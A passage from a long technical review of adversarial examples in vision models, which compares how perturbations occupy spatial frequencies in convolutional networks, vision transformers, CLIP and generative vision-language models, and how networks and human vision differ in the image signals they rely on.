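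Paul and Chen, by contrast, found that DeepFool perturbations for ViT-B/16 were spread across the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated at low frequencies. One possible reason is that a transformer's first layer processes each patch separately, so its gradient can change abruptly at patch borders, and abrupt changes contain many frequencies. DeepFool's perturbations are also much smaller than those in the other two studies, and Kim's group found that the ranking of architectures can change with the size of the attack.

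The studies also disagree about convolutional networks. Kim's group found mainly high-frequency distortion for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but Paul and Chen found mainly low-frequency perturbations for the same architecture, as Maiya's group did for a ResNet-18. On small images, then, attacks on convolutional networks tend to be high-frequency, but attacks on transformers do not. On ImageNet, plain transformers resist high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks do, but it is less certain that attacks on convolutional networks are consistently high-frequency there.

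### Transfer and useful features

Adversarial examples transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks, though less well than within each kind. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) includes a test with ImageNet examples made for ViT-B/16. A larger transformer, ViT-L/16, classified only 10.9 percent of them correctly, while a ResNet-50 classified 56.6 percent correctly. But a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images classified 60.4 percent correctly, about the same as the convolutional networks. Differences such as input size can therefore reduce transfer as much as a change of architecture.

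Shao's group found that adversarial examples made for transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. They suggest that non-robust features are high-frequency patterns specific to one model, and that perturbations made for transformers should transfer better because transformers use fewer of these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues gave the opposite explanation, that perturbations transfer because networks share non-robust features. Patterns specific to one model are closer to what Nakkiran called bugs.

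The evidence that transformers rely on useful non-robust features is indirect. A perturbation that fools both transformers and convolutional networks must alter something that both respond to, although that could be a shared flaw. In Bai's experiments, adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about the same amount for both, from 76.8 to 66.5 percent for the transformer DeiT-S and from 76.9 to 66.8 percent for the convolutional ResNet-50. Similar drops would be expected if both had stopped using useful but fragile features, though adversarial training may reduce accuracy for other reasons too.

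A direct test would be to train a transformer from scratch on adversarial examples with deterministic wrong labels, then test it on ordinary photographs. If it classified them poorly, the result would be hard to interpret, because transformers need strong augmentation when trained on ImageNet alone. Augmentation that blends or distorts the training images could weaken the faint patterns the network is supposed to learn.

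## Do the findings hold for vision-language models?

Most vision-language models process images with a vision transformer, so findings about that architecture should partly carry over. But these models learn from captions instead of class labels, and that could change which patterns in an image are worth learning.

### How CLIP matches images to text

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Training on large batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders so that each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding, and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

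To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat". The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp( τ · cos(z, tᵢ) ) / Σⱼ exp( τ · cos(z, tⱼ) ),

where z is the embedding of the image, tᵢ that of the i-th caption, cos the cosine of the angle between them, and τ a constant. Suppose there are two classes, τ is 100, and the cosines are 0.28 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 95 percent. If an attacker changes the cosines to 0.26 and 0.27, it falls to 27 percent, so a slight turn of the embedding is enough.

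Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which generates an answer. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

For CLIP, a feature is useful if it helps to pick out an image's caption from the others in the batch, rather than to predict a class label. The caption "a tabby asleep on a red sofa" makes the sofa and its colour useful, though a cat classifier could ignore both. Captions might therefore favour visible content over faint patterns, but they could also make some faint patterns more useful. For example, if an online shop compresses all its pictures in the same way and describes them in the same style, traces of the compression help to predict the caption.

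Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use in contrastive learning, but they tested it on images alone. Vision-language models also learn from captions, which supply much of the information that labels do, so the finding may not apply to them.

### CLIP's sensitivity to fine detail

CLIP is easy to attack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 image datasets, and PGD with an L-infinity budget of only 1/255 reduced its average accuracy from 63.6 percent to about 1 percent.

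They measured how strongly the loss responds to each frequency component of the image. Middle and high frequencies accounted for about 90 percent of the gradient's energy in three versions of CLIP that take 224-pixel images, and about 95 percent in a version that takes 336-pixel images. They conclude that CLIP puts disproportionate weight on these frequencies, which they equate with non-robust features.

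The percentages are weak evidence for that, because most frequencies are middle or high. The group's low-pass filter has a radius of 40, which covers 10.0 percent of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5 percent in a 336-pixel one. If they used the same radius to separate low frequencies from the rest in the gradients, an even spread would put 90.0 and 95.5 percent of the energy outside that radius, respectively, which is almost exactly what they found.

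Their attacks on single frequency bands are more informative. When PGD could change only the lowest frequencies, up to a radius of about 30, the embedding moved little, especially at budgets below 4/255. Attacks on higher bands moved it much further. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that budget it left visible ripples.

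Part of this eightfold difference again arises because the low band contains fewer frequencies. A radius of 30 covers about 5.6 percent of them, so an attack on a linear model equally sensitive to every frequency would need to be about four times as large in the low band as in the rest. The remaining factor of two suggests that CLIP is more sensitive to an average high frequency than to an average low one. Guo's group found the opposite for a convolutional network on ImageNet.

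CLIP is sensitive to fine detail but seems to need little of it to classify ordinary photographs. In the group's tests, low-pass filtering barely changed the embeddings of ordinary images. When the group used a low-pass filter as a simple defence, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images fell only from 63.9 to 58.1 percent. It fell further, from 65.2 to 54.0 percent, on a dataset of cars labelled by make and model, where small details matter more.

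Filtering sharply changed the embeddings of adversarial examples, even at a budget of 1/255. Images with random noise of up to 4/255 behaved like clean images, so high-frequency noise alone doesn't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the study that standard attacks on CLIP work through middle and high frequencies.

The group used the effect to build a defence. If filtering changes an image's embedding too much, the defence adjusts the image to move its embedding towards that of the filtered version and away from the original embedding. Average accuracy under the 1/255 attack rose to 58.1 percent.

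However, the defence may work partly because the attack reveals information about the correct caption. On Country211, where the task is to name the country a photograph was taken in, the defended model scored 22.9 percent on attacked images and only 16.6 percent on ordinary ones. An attack that pushes an embedding away from the correct caption reveals roughly where that caption lies, so moving away from the attacked embedding partly leads back to it. The ImageNet results at 4/255 fit this explanation. Defended accuracy was 60.3 percent when PGD pushed embeddings away from the correct caption, but 49.7 percent when it only pushed them away from the original image's embedding. Defended accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of the attack was in the high frequencies.

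### Low-frequency attacks on a generative model

A second study seems to contradict the first. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small generative model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about images. They ran PGD at 8/255 and filtered the perturbation at every step to keep only low or only high frequencies. Both versions worked about as well as an unrestricted attack, and they conclude that the model depends on all frequencies together.

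| | Nie and colleagues | Wani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP | Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Task | Match an image to a class caption | Answer a multiple-choice question |
| Budget | Varied, up to 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Measure | Gradient, movement of the embedding, damage at each budget | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Result | Low frequencies need about 8 times the budget | Success: 79% low, 82% high, 81% unrestricted |

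The results are compatible because one study measures how large an attack must be and the other measures how often a large attack succeeds. If the eightfold ratio for CLIP also holds at smaller budgets, a low-frequency attack at 8/255 would do as much damage as a high-frequency one at 1/255. An unrestricted attack at 1/255 leaves CLIP with almost no accuracy. Attacks in both bands could therefore be highly effective at 8/255 even if the model were much more sensitive to one band. The gap between 79 and 82 percent is only 13 questions out of 400.

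The models differ in more than size. Qwen3-VL has its own image encoder, and its answers also depend on a language model. To compare the models properly, one would attack both at a range of budgets, in bands with equal numbers of frequencies, and record the smallest budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

Two other tests by Wani's group are harder to interpret. Random noise in any frequency band, at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, changed about half of the answers. This is surprisingly high, since shifting the picture slightly changed only about 6 percent of the same model's answers in a larger sample. If random noise alone changes half of the answers, a success rate near 80 percent is weaker evidence of what the attack exploits.

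In the other test, the researchers filtered the images and recorded the smallest cutoff at which the model's answer changed. This cutoff was smaller for low-pass filters than for high-pass filters, which they interpret as sensitivity to missing high frequencies. But a low-pass filter with a small cutoff removes nearly everything, so the result could instead mean that the model tolerates losing most of the fine detail.

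Other work on generative models does not settle which band matters more. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) shows that changes at middle and high frequencies can alter a model's output, but it leaves out low frequencies because changes there were visible. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well several models detect patterns at each frequency and found no common profile, so a result for one model may not hold for another. The models tended to do worse on other tasks when images were altered at the frequencies they were most sensitive to.

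### How the question changes the result

An ordinary classifier always performs the same task, but a vision-language model may be asked to name the animal in a picture or read the small print on a label. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) points out that a standard image encoder receives only the image, so it processes its frequencies the same way whatever the question is. The language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder loses.

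The question can still affect how the language model uses the encoder's output. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) recorded how much attention each image patch received from the words of a question, then took the Fourier transform of this attention map. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on photographs and synthetic scenes, and damaged each image in 78 ways, for example with blur, compression or changes in brightness.

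Padding a question with polite instructions generally spread the map's energy over more frequencies in the later layers. It also made the model's confidence in the correct answer more stable when images were damaged, cutting the variance of the changes in confidence by 70 to 81 percent in the larger model. Accuracy changed much less, rising from 81.6 to 82.9 percent for the larger model on damaged photographs.

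High-frequency damage changed the model's confidence least in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Bucarelli and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that vision models are most vulnerable to fine-grained noise. The result does little to challenge the findings on adversarial perturbations, because the damage was not optimised to mislead the model. Also, only about 4 percent of the test cases involved mainly high-frequency damage, and damage at the same severity level could differ in energy.

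The attention maps also give little information about fine detail in the image. The maps for the photographs have only 12 by 16 patches, and their frequencies describe variation between patches, not the texture within them.

### What adversarial fine-tuning changes in CLIP

Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually make it robust by fine-tuning (further training) a finished model on adversarial examples. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared standard CLIP with two fine-tuned versions, FARE and TeCoA, to see which layers had changed.

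FARE's first-layer filters responded more strongly to low frequencies and less strongly to high ones than those in the original model. The layer had in effect become a low-pass filter. Similarly, adversarially trained convolutional networks have smoother filters than standard ones.

Fine-tuning also changed the first attention block, making its output almost the same for any image. The researchers compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in standard CLIP and 0.95 in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned block attended mainly to blank, bright areas, often in the background.

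The group's suggestion that white areas absorb small perturbations can be only partly true, because an attacker can still darken a white pixel by the full amount allowed, even though it can't be brightened. A simpler possibility is that a block with a nearly constant output passes on little of any perturbation, while the skip connection around it carries the image to later layers.

To test how much these early changes matter, they replaced parts of standard CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer raised accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, from 0 to 55.0 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7 percent, and replacing more layers added little.

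Low-pass filtering is unlikely to explain all of the first step. Binxiao Huang's group found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on low-pass images had almost no robustness, so the new first layer probably helps in other ways too. The result is most convincing if the attack targets each hybrid directly, since perturbations made for standard CLIP might not transfer to the hybrids.

Fine-tuning considerably lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the tests for *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, FARE averaged 50.1 percent on these images, 13.5 points below standard CLIP, though it kept 48.9 percent under PGD at 1/255. Some of the loss may come from giving up useful non-robust features, but some seems to come from overfitting. FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet, and when the researchers tested their hybrids on photographs of flowers, replacing the deeper layers lowered accuracy both with and without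 an attack.

They then left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred its input slightly and used a fixed attention pattern in the first block. Averaged over 16 datasets, their best version was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than FARE on ordinary images and 4.4 points more accurate under attack. Much of FARE's loss in accuracy therefore seems avoidable.

Robustness to small perturbations also does not extend to other kinds of difficult image. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP on unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 models misclassify them, and on objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog". The fine-tuned models averaged 34.2 percent accuracy on the photographs and 31.6 percent on the mislabelled objects, both lower than standard CLIP.

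### Traces of cameras and compression

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that caption-trained encoders store patterns people do not notice, and it does so without any attacks. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 image encoders. They compressed images with one of six JPEG settings, or sharpened or resized them, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding alone.

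Some caption-trained encoders, a group that includes CLIP, retained enough information to identify the JPEG setting of ImageNet images with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Accuracy also exceeded 80 percent for sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained on images without labels or captions generally retained the least information about these processing settings.

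The caption-trained encoders also retained information about the camera. The researchers covered the central 95 percent of each image to keep the classifier from using the subject of the photograph. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer with more than 20 percent accuracy for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 percent for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

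An encoder could store traces of an image's compression setting without this affecting its other uses, so the researchers separately tested whether the traces affect classification. They classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. When the compression setting was unrelated to the class, accuracy barely changed. But accuracy fell considerably for some encoders when training images of the correct class had a different setting from the test image and those of all other classes shared its setting. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected.

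They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the photograph of the same subject taken with the other type of camera. One encoder did this almost perfectly when the rest of the collection also came from that other type. When the rest came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, its success rate fell below 85 percent, because it sometimes rated a different subject from a similar camera as a closer match than the same subject from the other camera.

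Like non-robust features, these traces can influence a prediction even though people often cannot see them. They could also be useful in training if certain cameras or compression settings tend to occur with certain captions. But the study did not test whether an adversarial perturbation can reverse them or measure which frequencies they occupy. Compression and sharpening mainly affect fine detail, while two cameras may also differ in colour and contrast across the whole picture.

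Captions may not be the main cause. CLIP is usually trained with little augmentation, while training on images alone often uses random blurring and colour changes. These teach an encoder to ignore such differences. When Ramos and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with these augmentations, the traces of processing and their effect on classification became much weaker. Traces of the camera weakened less consistently. Augmentation cannot fully explain the traces, because SigLIP, which is also trained on captions without heavy augmentation, retains less information about JPEG compression than CLIP does.

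### The missing experiment with captions

None of these studies shows that perturbations for vision-language models contain useful features. For classifiers, the strongest evidence came from training new networks on mislabelled adversarial examples, and no one seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with captions or a generative model. The nearest work is probably *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which trained CLIP from scratch on adversarial images but paired them with their correct captions. This teaches a model to ignore the perturbations rather than learn from them.

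Researchers could adapt the experiment to CLIP using the deterministic rule. They would perturb every picture of a frog until a standard CLIP matched it to "a photo of a horse", pair it with that caption, and do the same for the other classes. They would then train a new CLIP on these pairs and test it on ordinary photographs. If it matched real horses to "horse" more often than chance, the perturbations must have contained information that helps identify real horses. Short captions like these would make the task close to ordinary classification, so a second version should perturb each image toward a full caption taken from an image of a different subject. The computation required need not rule this out, since Ramos's group trained their version of CLIP from scratch on 15 million captioned images.

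A generative model would be harder to test because its language model and image encoder have usually already learned from many correctly described pictures. A good score after training on wrong answers might only reflect that earlier training. At least the image encoder would have to start from random weights.

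## How do networks and people differ in the image signals they use?

Experiments that give people and networks the same task suggest that people rely mostly on a narrow band of middle frequencies and that networks use a wider range. Many of the arguments so far are based on assumptions about what people see, not on measurements like these. Haohan Wang's group, for instance, assumed that people perceive only the low frequencies of a photograph.

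### Masking one band at a time

Critical-band masking adds noise to one range of spatial frequencies at a time and measures how much noise a viewer tolerates before failing to recognise the object. If even strong noise in a band does not impair recognition, the viewer does not need that band. The method comes from research on hearing, and vision researchers later used it to study how people read letters.

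Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort grey ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. People had unlimited time. The researchers reduced the photographs to 20 percent of their original contrast and added noise at four strengths in seven frequency bands. The bands were centred at frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per image. Each was one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was twice its lowest.

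Using equal noise in every octave is reasonable for photographs because every octave has about the same total energy. Under the 1/f² rule, doubling the frequency cuts the energy at each frequency to a quarter, but each octave has four times as many frequencies as the one below it.

For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. They turned these thresholds into scores, adding one point for each halving of the tolerated noise, and fitted a bell curve to the seven scores. The bandwidth is the width of this curve at half its height.

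The human band was 1.00 octave wide (a factor of 2 in frequency), from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves (a factor of about 5) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (a factor of about 63) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks' bands extended beyond the human one on both sides, so noise that people could tolerate made networks fail.

The position of the human band also matters for the frequency explanation, because studies of ImageNet-sized pictures have placed the boundary between low and high frequencies inside that band, at radii of 30, 40 and 50. Some of the detail labelled high-frequency in these studies is therefore what people rely on most.

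### Adversarial training and the human band

Subramanian's group also compared versions of one ResNet-50 trained with adversarial L2 budgets from 0 to 5. Larger budgets generally made the band wider, and so less like the human one. This fits poorly with the view that robustness makes networks more human-like. Adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients and tend to depend less on fine detail, but in this comparison they became more sensitive to kinds of noise that people can ignore. Depending less on fine detail is compatible with having a less human-like band, because the human band is in the middle frequencies and a network can shift towards low frequencies without getting closer to it.

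However, some of the widening may come from the scoring. Suppose a network scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the seven bands, giving a curve 3 octaves wide at half its height. If training halves the noise that the network tolerates in every band, each score rises by 1 and the width grows to 4 octaves, even though the network's relative sensitivity to the different frequencies hasn't changed. This could well have happened here, since the more robust networks were also more sensitive to noise at their peak. Yin's group had found that adversarial training reduces accuracy on low-contrast images, the only kind this test uses.

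The width of the band also varies between networks. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, applied the same method to more than 1,200 models. Larger models and those trained on more data tended to have narrower bands, and one version of BEiT-V2, a vision transformer trained with help from CLIP, matched the human curve. Extrapolating from the trend with size, they predict that a model would need about 31 billion weights to reach one octave. Some existing models already have human-like bands, so size can't be the only factor. Models with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on sketches, silhouettes and damaged images, though the correlation was modest (−0.4). The study did not test adversarial attacks.

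### Networks guided by brain activity

A more direct way to make a network human-like is to train it to match brain activity. Shao and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-18s that learned to classify 50 ImageNet classes while also matching brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network matched one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Networks that matched later regions were more robust. Networks that matched random signals, or brain responses to the wrong photographs, did not gain robustness in this way.

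To find out whether a change in frequency use explains the gain, the researchers made PGD perturbations at 4/255 and divided their energy into six bands. They then compared each band's share of the energy with the gain in robustness across ten guided and control networks. The clearest correlations were:

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
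| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Taken alone, this evidence suggests that relying on the human band makes networks robust. To test this, Shao's group trained new networks without brain data and pushed them towards chosen frequencies. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they scrambled the phase of the waves outside one band. This kept each wave's strength but shifted its stripes at random, so only the unscrambled band still showed the object properly.

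Networks pushed towards the human band became less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger push reduced robustness more. Pushing networks towards frequencies below 3.5, or towards the broader range that survives a blur, left robustness about the same or slightly higher. These networks' perturbations shifted much further towards low frequencies than those of the brain-guided networks, but the networks gained less robustness. Training on a mixture of images, some preserving the human band and others the lowest frequencies, also reduced robustness.

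In a reverse test, Shao and colleagues scrambled only one frequency band at a time. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more. The frequency-trained networks also showed little or no increase in similarity to brain activity, although this comparison used scans from only one person. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

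The experiment is good evidence that frequency is not a sufficient explanation. It is weaker evidence that the human band is harmful, because scrambling all the other frequencies also trains a network to ignore low frequencies, which the reverse test suggests matter more. Even if a network uses the band that contains the useful information, it still has to learn which patterns in that band to use.

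### Training on what an infant sees

One of the blurs in that study imitated human development. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and some researchers think this helps people learn robust vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the data represented two months of life.

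To imitate poor contrast vision, they took the Fourier transform of each image and deleted every wave whose energy fell below

T = β · P_max · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P_max is the energy of the strongest wave, C is human contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows up, so faint waves appear late in training.

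The researchers tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Adults choose the shape about 96 percent of the time. A standard ResNet-50 did so 34 percent of the time and the main infant-trained version 83 percent, though the infant-trained version was 4.3 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Accuracy under their strongest PGD attack rose from 11 to 39 percent. That attack was probably fairly mild, since the usual attacks leave standard networks with almost no accuracy.

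Contrast mattered more than sharpness. In a smaller experiment, networks chose the shape 73 percent of the time when only contrast developed, but 41 percent when only sharpness did. Contrast was also the main source of robustness. This supports the idea that patterns are fragile because they are faint, whatever their frequency. Blurring removes fine detail whether it is strong or weak, while the contrast threshold removes weak waves at any frequency, so the network does not learn early on to depend on them.

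The order of the stages also mattered. Networks that saw the same range of degraded images in random order chose the shape less often. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks but did worse than the infant-trained networks on random noise and many kinds of image damage. Their training also took 4.6 times as much computing time.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach without labels in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks on videos of objects that went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, and the networks learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly. This made the networks better at recognising objects in damaged images. The benchmark covers noise, blur, weather and digital damage rather than adversarial attacks, so the result provides little evidence about non-robust features.

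### Small perturbations that sway people

If people and networks use entirely different features, adversarial perturbations should have no systematic effect on people's choices. Early evidence on this was disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict how a network would label an image made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement was weak, varied a lot between images, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues. Many of the images in this debate were also not subtle, such as patterns resembling television static.

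*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of small changes to photographs. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". When the perturbation had a large L-infinity limit of 32/255, people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than when the same perturbation was added upside down. Some of the extra errors may have occurred because the perturbation hid important parts of the object. With unlimited time, people still misclassified 13.5 percent of the cat and dog images, compared with 8.9 percent when the perturbation was upside down.

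The later experiments avoided this problem. Participants saw two perturbed copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose which looked more like a given class. For example, one copy of an omelette might carry a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". On some trials participants chose which looked more like a cat, and on others which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the cleaner copy could not produce the effect. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and 389 people took part in this version. On average, they chose the network's target 5 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing.

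At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the perturbation's target 52 percent of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 percent of the time. If viewers guess whenever a perturbation has no effect on them, and guessing picks the target half the time, then the perturbations determined about 4 percent of the human choices and 71 percent of the network's.

The method probably favoured patterns that people might also use, because the perturbations had to fool several networks at once and keep working after the researchers rotated, resized or moved the image. Crawford's group found that useful features tend to survive such changes while bugs do not. The result shows that some perturbations sway people, but an ordinary attack on one network might sway them less.

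People also responded more to perturbations made with vision transformers than to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

Perturbations can have much larger effects on people when they come from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which images optimised for such networks also changed people's judgements. *L-WISE* (2024) helps people learn to recognise difficult categories by using small perturbations to make each picture a clearer example of its class. The method sometimes adds things that were not in the original picture, such as the outline of a second antelope.

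Brain scans provide similar evidence. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied models that predict activity in brain areas specialised for faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations too small for people to notice revealed brain-like patterns of response in models built from robustified networks, but not in those built from standard ones.

### Where people and robust networks disagree

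Reznik's group used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, using four adversarially trained ImageNet models. For example, one model might label a picture a lion and another a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements for each of the 1,008 pictures.

Each model predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, whereas the majority answer of the other participants did so 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The two models being compared always gave opposite answers, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them. This design fixed the average over the four models at 50 percent, however well they modeled human perception. The results still show that no model was clearly better than the others, and that robust models can be confidently wrong about pictures that people classify consistently.

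A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust models, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, a network can resist small perturbations and still have a different boundary between two classes than people do.

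### The size of a network's concepts

The disagreement is much greater for images that look like nothing at all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied every possible input that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

PM = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

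where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90 percent confident.

They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance in direction j. Four directions with equal variance give d = 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 12²/84 ≈ 1.7, because most of the variation is in one direction.

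For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for photographs of any one class it was about 10. For a standard ImageNet network, d was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, tested with a threshold on caption similarity instead of probability, gave similar results, and its d was just as high for a caption of random letters. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, networks assign vastly more images to "cat" than people would, and nearly all of those images look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment.

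They argue that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space of images will be close to any given image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where D is the number of inputs, d here is the ellipsoid's dimension and R is its typical radius. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the first term. With 3,072 inputs, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But even this is a distance of about 7, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 1.7. High dimension alone therefore does not bring the set within an attacker's reach in this model.

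Real networks fit the general prediction. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images. Even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions, far more than photographs have. Most samples still looked like noise, but in one network with about 71 percent accuracy under attack, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. Samples from robust networks also had more of their energy at low frequencies, as photographs do, while those from standard networks had almost flat spectra.

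The method itself partly produces the correlation with robustness. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to random noise is enough to make it confidently see a cat, so the sample stays close to its starting point. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the samples will too. The variances support this suspicion. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, in every direction, and the variances of the standard networks' samples clustered around 0.1. With a robust network, the noise has to change much more, so more structure can appear. The dimension may therefore be another measure of vulnerability rather than its cause.

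Salvatore's group also argues that non-robust features can't explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stopped using faint patterns would need larger changes to turn noise into an image it classifies as a cat, so its set should shrink for that reason too.

### Different features, or different weights?

These results may mean that networks use features that people lack. Alternatively, people and networks may share many features but weight them differently and tolerate different amounts of interference.

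The strict version of the first reading is hard to maintain, because it implies that people should have stayed at 50 percent in the side-by-side comparisons however long they looked. Even changes of 2/255 shifted their choices slightly. The overlap between the human and network frequency bands also fits the second reading, though people and networks can use the same frequencies without using the same patterns. If Springer's group is right that many non-robust features are small parts of familiar objects, people could respond weakly to these parts while relying on the whole shape.

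However, a small effect on people could mean that they respond weakly to everything in a perturbation, or that they respond strongly to a small part of it and not at all to the rest. Nakkiran's perturbations could help to separate these possibilities, since they fool one network but contain almost no features that other networks can use. If people responded to ordinary perturbations but not to his, that would suggest that people share some of the networks' useful features. If strengthening the ordinary perturbations then changed what people saw, people and networks would differ mainly in how much weight they give to the same features. If the stronger perturbations only looked like more noise, most of the features would be ones that people don't use.

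The evidence that people and networks share features is currently strongest for adversarially trained networks, whose perturbations can change what people see. For standard networks, there is evidence of some overlap, but it could be small. Even if people and networks give the same features different weight, that does not easily explain why networks confidently classify images that look like static to people as bedrooms or cats. People seem able to recognise that an image contains no object, whereas an ordinary classifier must always choose one of its classes and has never trained on noise. Part of the gap may therefore come from the task networks learn rather than the features they use.
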